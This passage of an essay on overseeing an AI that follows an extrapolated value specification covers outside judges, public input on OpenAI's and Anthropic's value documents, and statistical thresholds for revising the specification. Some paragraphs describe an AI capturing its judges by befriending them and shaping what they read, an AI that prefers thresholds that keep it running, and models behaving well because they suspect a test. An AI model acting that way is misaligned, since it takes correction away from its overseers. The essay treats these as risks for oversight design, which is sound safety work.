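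A Last Judge could even harm such a person. If the designers were aiming at a target that is terrible for Bill, the judge might catch software faults that would have prevented them from reaching it. Cederborg thinks the judge might be good for Bill if the target also gave Bill influence over preferences that refer to him, but does not regard this as settled.

The proposal directly addresses Cederborg's example of the 1% who want a hell for everyone else. Because their wish concerns the other 99%, each of those people would have influence over whether the AI adopts it, without having to outweigh the fanatics. The proposal also uses information that no central judge has, because Bill knows more about how a rule affects his life than someone reviewing a forecast for eight billion people.

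Whether this is an outside check depends on who exercises the influence. An extrapolated Bill acting for the actual one has the weaknesses of any extrapolated judge. If the actual Bill exercises the influence himself, he may reject something he would want on reflection, as Fred rejects box B. One compromise would let the AI overrule the actual Bill in some cases but require it to log each override for inspectors to see. If the AI overrules one person in a thousand in most towns but one in ten in a particular town, the inspectors should investigate that town.

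The proposal also has to define when a preference refers to someone. A wish to marry Anna refers to Anna, and she alone should be able to block it. But a wish to free slaves also refers to their owners, and a wish to imprison murderers refers to murderers. That may be why "influence" is a better term than "veto". The proposal also leaves out beings who do not exist yet. If 80% of extrapolated people approve a rule that lets anyone create conscious beings and torture them, the victims have no say when the AI adopts it.

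### Objections to outside judges

An outside judge usually knows less than the AI. A beginner watching a grandmaster sacrifice her queen will think she has blundered, and he would ruin her game if he could take the move back, but he can still see who won. Outside judges are similarly better at assessing results than methods, so they should be slow to object to a policy merely because they do not understand it. But the rules of chess determine who won, whereas people who disagree about values may also disagree about whether a policy has worked. The judges' ignorance matters least for results that almost nobody would dispute, such as a large number of deaths.

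An AI or a human faction might capture the judges. An AI could befriend a permanent judge, learn her weaknesses and shape what she reads. Drawing five new judges by lot each time would make this harder, because under the rule that two objections are enough, the AI would have to win over at least four of the five. The lottery gives no protection if the AI has influenced the whole population the judges are drawn from, which is a reason to take some judges from communities outside the specification. Human factions also have a motive to capture the judges, because anyone who controls an off switch can gain a great deal by threatening to use it.

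The objection from moral progress is harder to answer. Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have a veto over the future, and a veto held by the Americans of 1800 might have done harm. A panel drawn from voters would have consisted almost entirely of white men. Drawing it from everyone would have been fairer, but slaves made up only about 17% of the population. About 61% of panels of five would have included at least one slave, and only about 20% would have included at least two. The two-objection rule would therefore have failed to protect slaves in most cases, and it would have let any two slaveholders on a panel block abolition.

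These figures are a reason to reserve places on the panel for the people whom a decision affects most, and to separate the power to raise an alarm from the power to stop a decision. If two slaveholders on a panel can only start an investigation, their objection delays abolition a little. A specification that keeps slavery will be noticed if a single slave can start an investigation. This arrangement will also produce more false alarms.

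### Public input on AI value documents

No company has adopted an extrapolated value specification. But OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents describing the values they want their models to have, and both have sought outside opinions on the documents.

In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people from 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 requests where people might reasonably disagree about the best reply. The participants ranked four answers to each request and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. The model and the participants agreed about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility and fairness, while disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

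One change concerned political persuasion. The old wording allowed "general persuasive political content", which left unclear whether a message about a particular candidate counted as general. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reports that the new wording allows political content written for a broad audience, even when it concerns a particular politician or party, as long as it does not exploit the characteristics of particular people or groups to manipulate them.

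OpenAI did not adopt two other changes that many participants wanted. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), it refused to allow more political content tailored to individuals because this risked targeting people on a large scale, and it put off allowing erotica for adults until after more research and product work. There is a good argument for the refusal, since participants considered each request on its own, and a persuasive message that looks harmless alone may be dangerous when a model writes a million of them. But a company could dismiss almost any unwelcome opinion by saying that outsiders have not seen the whole picture.

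The study was only partly independent of OpenAI. Participants applied their own standards, but OpenAI selected the requests, so people could not object to a fault that none of the requests brought out. OpenAI also used a model it had trained to determine what the Spec implied, and it acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced the results. OpenAI's internal reviewers then decided what to change, and nobody asked the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. OpenAI also says that changes are less likely for rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy. This protects important rules from a small and unrepresentative survey, but it also means that outside opinion has the least effect on the rules where an error would matter most.

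OpenAI tried two ways of turning the answers into proposals. In one, a model looked for disagreements, drafted changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes. The researcher noticed in one conversation that participants would want the model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this preference. It can handle far more responses, but it relies on OpenAI's model to interpret them and draft changes to the text.

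OpenAI describes the Spec as an evolving document, with a process for modifying individual elements as the company learns from use and feedback. This is close to what Popper recommended. If complaints about political answers rise after the company rewrites one sentence about political content, the rewrite is an obvious possible cause. The reorganization of October 2026 changed much more at once, so a later change in behaviour would be harder to trace to any one passage.

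Anthropic made a similarly broad change in January 2026, when it replaced Claude's 2023 constitution, a list of principles from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights (Fortune, 2026). *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) presents the replacement as a full explanation of the company's intentions and the reasons behind them. The company wanted Claude to apply broad principles in situations that no rule anticipates. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) adds that training a model on a narrow rule can have wide effects. For example, a model that learns to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this does not help the person, may conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person.

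Askell and colleagues concede that clear rules make violations easier to identify and that relying on judgment makes a model harder to evaluate. They respond partly by keeping a few absolute prohibitions. They also ask Claude to prioritize human oversight over its other values, even when it is confident that it is right, because training may have given it mistaken values without anyone noticing. Claude may disagree, but it should not undermine an instruction to stop from people with the proper authority. This oversight is more a power to stop Claude than to direct it, although Anthropic also directs Claude by writing the constitution and training the model.

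Anthropic expects that parts of Claude's constitution will come to look misguided, "perhaps even deeply wrong in retrospect", and intends to revise it. The Decoder reports that the company sought comments from experts in law, philosophy, theology and psychology, and from earlier versions of Claude. Although Anthropic chose the experts, they could bring standards from outside the company. The earlier Claude models had learned from Anthropic's previous principles, so their comments were closer to an internal check. The models might well have found unclear passages, but they were less likely to object to an assumption they had learned from Anthropic.

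When a developer publishes its specification, outsiders can compare it with what the models do, as Zhang and colleagues did with OpenAI's Model Spec. Askell and colleagues also promise that Anthropic will report where Claude's behaviour departs from what Anthropic intended. However, the UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that recent models often suspect they are being tested. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere.

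## Deciding when the warning signals justify revision

Regret surveys, comparisons between runs and outside inspectors can all raise false alarms, so someone has to decide how much evidence justifies revising the specification. The answer depends on how likely an error is and how much harm would come from revising a sound specification or keeping a faulty one.

### Combining signals

As before, start with a 10% chance of error, or odds of 1:9. A survey finds more regret than the AI forecast, which is twice as likely if the specification is faulty and raises the chance to about 18%. An inspector then reports that people are worse off, which is also twice as likely if the specification is faulty. If the two signals are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply:

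1/9 × 2 × 2 = 4/9,

which is a chance of about 31%. But if the inspector merely repeated what she had read in the survey, her report adds nothing, and the chance stays at 18%.

Many pairs of signals fall between these extremes. The team should ask how likely the second signal is given that the first has appeared. If inspectors who have seen a bad survey object to 75% of faulty specifications and 50% of sound ones, an objection multiplies the odds of error by only 1.5, which brings the chance of error to 25%. Signals can also depend on each other when nobody has copied anyone. For example, a recession could increase both regret and complaints to inspectors even if the specification is sound.

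The team must also count the checks that gave no signal. Suppose the chance of error starts at 10%, and the team makes four independent checks, each of which gives a signal for 60% of faulty specifications and 30% of sound ones. Each check that gives no signal multiplies the odds of error by 40/70, or about 0.57. If two checks give signals and two don't, the chance of error is about 13%. A critic who mentioned only the two signals would put it at 31%.

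### The threshold for acting

Let *p* be the chance that the specification is faulty, *F* the cost of acting on a false alarm, and *M* the cost of missing an error. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and doing nothing has an expected cost of *pM*. Acting is therefore better when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, which is the same as

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a missed error is four times as bad as a false alarm, revision is justified once the probability of an error exceeds 20%. That probability is 18% after one signal, just below the threshold, and 31% after two independent signals, which is enough to justify revision.

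Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) write the threshold as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. They warn against counting an outcome twice, once in defining the disease and again in measuring the benefit of treatment. A team could easily make this mistake with a specification. If the team calls a specification faulty only when its errors will do serious harm, *p* already includes the chance of harm, so the team should not also reduce *M* because many errors turn out to be harmless.

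Djulbegovic and colleagues also let patients give the harms of treatment more or less weight. Someone who minds needless interference twice as much would set *F* at 2, which raises the threshold to 33%, and would not act on the two signals. People can therefore agree about the evidence and still disagree about what to do. The AI should not use its extrapolation to settle this disagreement, because a faulty extrapolation might imply that people hardly mind missed errors. *M* would then be close to zero, and the threshold would be so high that almost no evidence could justify revision.

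### Investigate, pause or reopen

A team can respond to warning signals by investigating, pausing the part of the specification that seems to be causing trouble, or reopening the whole specification. Each response in the table is taken in addition to those above it, so the table lists only the costs and benefits it adds. The figures are invented, and the last column assumes that the chance of error starts at 10% and that each signal doubles the odds.

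| Response | Cost if the specification is sound | Harm prevented if it is faulty | Threshold | Independent signals needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | 0.3 | 1.7 | 15% | 1 |
| Pause the affected part | 1 | 4 | 20% | 2 |
| Reopen the specification | 6 | 6 | 50% | 4 |

Using a single threshold for both investigating and reopening the specification would work badly. At 15%, the team would reopen the specification after every bad survey, and at 50%, it would not investigate until four signals had appeared. Reopening is risky because it puts settled questions back in dispute and gives whoever rewrites the specification a chance to steer it.

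Investigating is worthwhile only if the result could change the decision. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. A doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, and should treat without testing above the upper one. Similarly, if a team is already 95% sure that a rule is killing people, it should pause the rule before investigating.

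Health services already respond differently to weaker and stronger warning signals. HQIP's *Detection and management of outliers for National Clinical Audits* (2017), guidance for comparing British hospitals, calls a result more than two standard deviations from the expected one an "alert" and one more than three away an "alarm". If every hospital performed exactly as expected, about 5% would still pass the two-deviation threshold by chance, and about 0.2% would pass the three-deviation threshold. The regulator accepts that an alert may be due to chance, but expects a hospital with an alarm to produce an action plan.

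HQIP also notes that with large numbers of patients, a difference can be statistically significant without mattering clinically. In a survey of a million people, a rise in regret from 5% to 5.1% would be more than four standard deviations. A team should therefore decide in advance how large a change would matter and how sure it needs to be that the change is real.

Britain's organ transplant service, NHSBT, responds to warning signals in stages. When a running tally of deaths or failed transplants at a centre crosses a preset limit, its *Standard Operating Procedure for Transplanting Centre Following a Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Signal* (2025) requires the centre to explain each case in writing, usually within four to six weeks. If signals recur or the explanation is unsatisfactory, a panel whose clinicians have no links to the centre may visit. If problems persist and the centre does not make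 the necessary changes, the health service may ask it to close temporarily.

A warning threshold can be more sensitive when the response to crossing it is mild. Duckett, Coory and Sketcher-Baker (2007), in *Identifying variations in quality of care in Queensland hospitals*, report that about a third of the 87 hospitals they monitored crossed a limit for local investigation within three years. That would be far too many if hospitals were closed for crossing the limit.

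### Monitoring for years

The more often a team checks for errors, the more likely it is to get a false alarm. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a team that makes an independent check every month has a 46% chance of at least one in a year, and is almost certain to have one within ten years. To keep the yearly chance at 5%, the team would have to set the threshold so that each check had only a 0.43% chance of a false alarm.

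Checking many things at once also makes false alarms likely. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2011) discusses monitoring more than 200,000 indicators of hospital mortality. Even with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm for each, about 200 would signal when nothing was wrong.

A *CUSUM chart*, short for cumulative sum, deals with repeated checks by adding up evidence as it arrives. Factories used it first, to detect small, lasting changes in production. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, adapted it to surgery. Their chart updates a total after each patient:

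*X*<sub>t</sub> = max(0, *X*<sub>t−1</sub> + *W*<sub>t</sub>).

*X*<sub>t</sub> is the total after patient *t*, and *W*<sub>t</sub> is that patient's score. The score is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio that compares doubled odds of death with the usual odds. A death raises the total and a survival lowers it. The chart signals when the total reaches a limit. Because the total cannot fall below zero, years of good results cannot offset a later deterioration.

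The scores depend on how risky each operation was. For the patients at lowest risk, a death adds 0.67 and a survival subtracts 0.024. For one group of high-risk patients, a death adds 0.26 and a survival subtracts 0.43. With a limit of 4.5, seven deaths in a row among the lowest-risk patients would trigger a signal.

Steiner and colleagues used data on 6,994 heart operations at one British centre, where 461 patients died within 30 days. With the limit at 4.5, their chart would give a false alarm about once in 9,600 patients, or once in nine years. If the odds of death doubled, it would signal after an average of 215 patients. A simpler chart that added up actual minus expected deaths, with the same rate of false alarms, would take 485 patients. Raising the limit makes false alarms rarer but detection slower.

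A team could monitor regret in the same way. Suppose the AI forecasts that 5% of people will regret a rule, and the team wants to find out quickly if the true figure is 10%. Each randomly chosen person who regrets the rule adds ln(0.10/0.05), or 0.69, to a running total, and each person who doesn't subtracts 0.05. If the true figure is 10%, the total will reach 4.5 after roughly 200 answers.

The chart can detect only a departure from its baseline. For some organs, NHSBT compares a transplant centre with its own past, so a centre that has always done badly may never trigger a signal. A chart based on the AI's forecasts would likewise miss a bad rule if the AI had correctly predicted its unpopularity. The team should keep the AI from revising the baseline to fit each new survey, or regret could climb slowly from 5% to 50% without a signal. Steiner and colleagues make the same criticism of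 surgical charts that keep updating their standard of good performance.

### When waiting costs most

Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, applied a related method to the records of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered many of his patients. The method could have raised an alarm in 1985 or not until 1997, depending on which data they used and what they compared his death rate with.

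Responding to an alarm can take longer than detecting the problem. Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018), in *National hospital mortality surveillance system*, studied a system that uses CUSUM charts to monitor deaths in English hospitals. After a chart crossed its limit, a letter took a median of 15 weeks to reach the hospital. The regulator's cases then stayed open for a median of 23 weeks.

The surgical centre in Steiner and colleagues' study performed about 1,000 operations a year. If the odds of death had doubled, the chart would have signalled after about 11 weeks and roughly 12 excess deaths. If the surgeons had then carried on unchanged through delays like those in the English system, there would have been another 40 or so excess deaths. Pausing risky operations during the investigation could therefore save more lives than making the chart more sensitive.

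When harm is irreversible, a team may need to act before any alarm. Suppose an AI plans a permanent change to people's minds. If missing an error would cause a loss of 39 instead of 4, and delay still causes a loss of 1, the threshold falls to 1/40, or 2.5%. The chance of error is already 10%, so the AI should not go ahead until other evidence has brought it below that. With the error rates used earlier, three independent checks that raise no alarm would reduce it to about 2.0%. Regret cannot be one of these checks, because people cannot regret the change until it has happened. A trial with a few volunteers might supply some evidence, however.

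Delay can also cause irreversible harm. If the change is the only cure for a disease that is killing people, *F* may be as large as *M*, which would put the threshold at 50%.

### Finding the cause

A warning signal can have different causes. Yudkowsky lists several reasons why he might disagree with what a CEV did. He might have missed some considerations, his own extrapolated wishes might differ from humanity's, or he might be someone who would find fault with anything. The extrapolation might also be wrong, or a different starting procedure might have worked out differently. Only the last two would be reasons to change the specification.

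Suppose that 15% of people regret having erased their painful memories, when the AI forecast 5%. A team could look for the cause in this order:

1. **Faulty execution.** Run the procedure again with the same settings, and try it on cases with known answers. The software may have dropped some of its data.
2. **Bad data.** Ask a sample of people whether the AI's records describe them correctly. It may have recorded a wish for help with nightmares as a wish to forget.
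3. **Misapplication.** Check which cases the AI treated as covered by the verdict. It may have counted grief for a dead parent as a "painful memory" that people would want to lose.
4. **Wrong idealization.** Ask whether the extrapolation used the right conditions. It may have given people statistics about traumatic memories but no sense of what it is like to live without them.

Hospital investigations follow a similar sequence. Under HQIP's guidance, the auditors have ten working days to check their own analysis before they contact a hospital. The hospital can then report errors in the data or offer another explanation. The investigation ends if correcting the data removes the anomaly; otherwise it continues.

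Mohammed and Stevens (2007), in *Performance monitoring in Australia and England*, describe the causes of an unusual death rate as a pyramid. Data errors and differences between patients are at the base, and the people who provide care are at the top. They expect most explanations to lie near the base. For example, the inquiry into Shipman's murders flagged two other doctors whose death rates seemed unacceptably high. Investigators found that these doctors had many patients in nursing homes, which the statistical adjustment had not accounted for.

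Cecil and colleagues' figures fit the pyramid less well. Of 154 alerts that the regulator pursued, hospitals attributed 14% to recording errors alone and 2% to an unusual mix of patients, but found care that needed improving in 69%. These investigations had no comparison group, though, and a hospital that looks for imperfect care after an alert will probably find some. A team investigating a specification could guard against this by giving its investigators some cases that triggered no alarm, without telling them which ones.

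Checking the software before judging the idealization makes sense even if wrong idealizations are common. Rerunning software takes little effort, and people who disagree about morality can agree on the result, whereas judging an idealization requires a moral argument. That argument would also be premature if the software had not carried out the idealization correctly.

Finding one fault does not rule out another. In 36% of the pursued alerts, hospitals found problems with both care and recording. The team should therefore correct each fault and see whether the alarm persists before closing the case.

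Ruling out the simpler causes also doesn't prove that the idealization is wrong. Mohammed and Stevens warn against automatically blaming poor care for whatever a statistical adjustment leaves unexplained. Suppose an alarm has a 40% chance of being a coincidence, a 50% chance of coming from execution, data or misapplication, and a 10% chance of coming from the idealization. Ruling out execution, data and misapplication leaves an 80% chance of coincidence and a 20% chance that the idealization is the cause. The team would need new evidence before rewriting the idealization.

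Repeated alerts are not always evidence that a specification needs revision. Cecil and colleagues found that 52% of hospitals with several alerts for the same condition within a year reported problems with care, compared with 75% of those with a single alert. There were only 27 groups of repeated alerts, but a harmless cause can keep triggering the same alert until someone corrects it.

Each stage of the investigation needs a deadline. Otherwise, people who want to protect the idealization could keep asking for one more check of the data while the harm continues.

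### Thresholds that favour present opinion

The threshold for revision can also be too low. If Yudkowsky is right that any good future will contain something that would horrify people today, a team that reopens the specification at every strong objection will never keep a good specification.

Suppose a sound specification departs from present opinion on 20 questions, and each departure has an independent 10% chance of provoking enough protest to reopen the specification. There is then an 88% chance that it will be reopened. A faulty specification that copies present opinion would provoke no such protests. If the team starts with equal numbers of both and discards those that are reopened, it will lose most of the sound ones, and about 89% of the specifications it keeps as extrapolations will be copies of present opinion.

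Raising every threshold would avoid this but would also exclude justified complaints. As with the panels of judges, an objection should be enough to start an investigation, but reopening the specification should take more evidence. That evidence could be a fault the investigators have located, a badly wrong forecast, or the violation of a moral judgment as secure as the one against torture for entertainment. Unpopularity alone would not be enough. Yudkowsky says he would feel no obligation to change his opinions to match a CEV, and people can likewise keep disagreeing with a specification without having to replace it.

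### Who should set the thresholds

People who could be harmed by a false alarm or a missed error, including those who would lose a benefit during a pause, should help decide how much weight each mistake gets, because no statistical formula can determine which is worse. Statisticians can then use those weights to set thresholds for surveys and charts. The AI and its builders can supply information but should not make the final decision, because both have reasons to prefer a threshold that leaves the AI running.

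The team should fix the limits, like the list of moral judgments, before adoption and before anyone has seen what the specification recommends. NHSBT chooses its limits in advance by simulating how quickly they would detect a real deterioration and how often they would give false alarms. The team could similarly plant faults in simulated specifications and count how many its checks find, although it would learn little about faults that nobody thought to plant.

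A team will sometimes need to change its limits. In *Summary of CUSUM monitoring of outcomes following liver transplantation*, Wallis and Taylor (2025) counted one signal in 48 monthly reports over the six months to October 2025, and it required no formal response. A team that had 20 signals in 48 reports, and found no fault behind any of them, would have good reason to raise a limit. HQIP requires an explicit justification for departing from its standard limits. A team should likewise publish its reasons, and apply a new limit only to later data so that nobody can cancel a signal by raising the limit afterwards.
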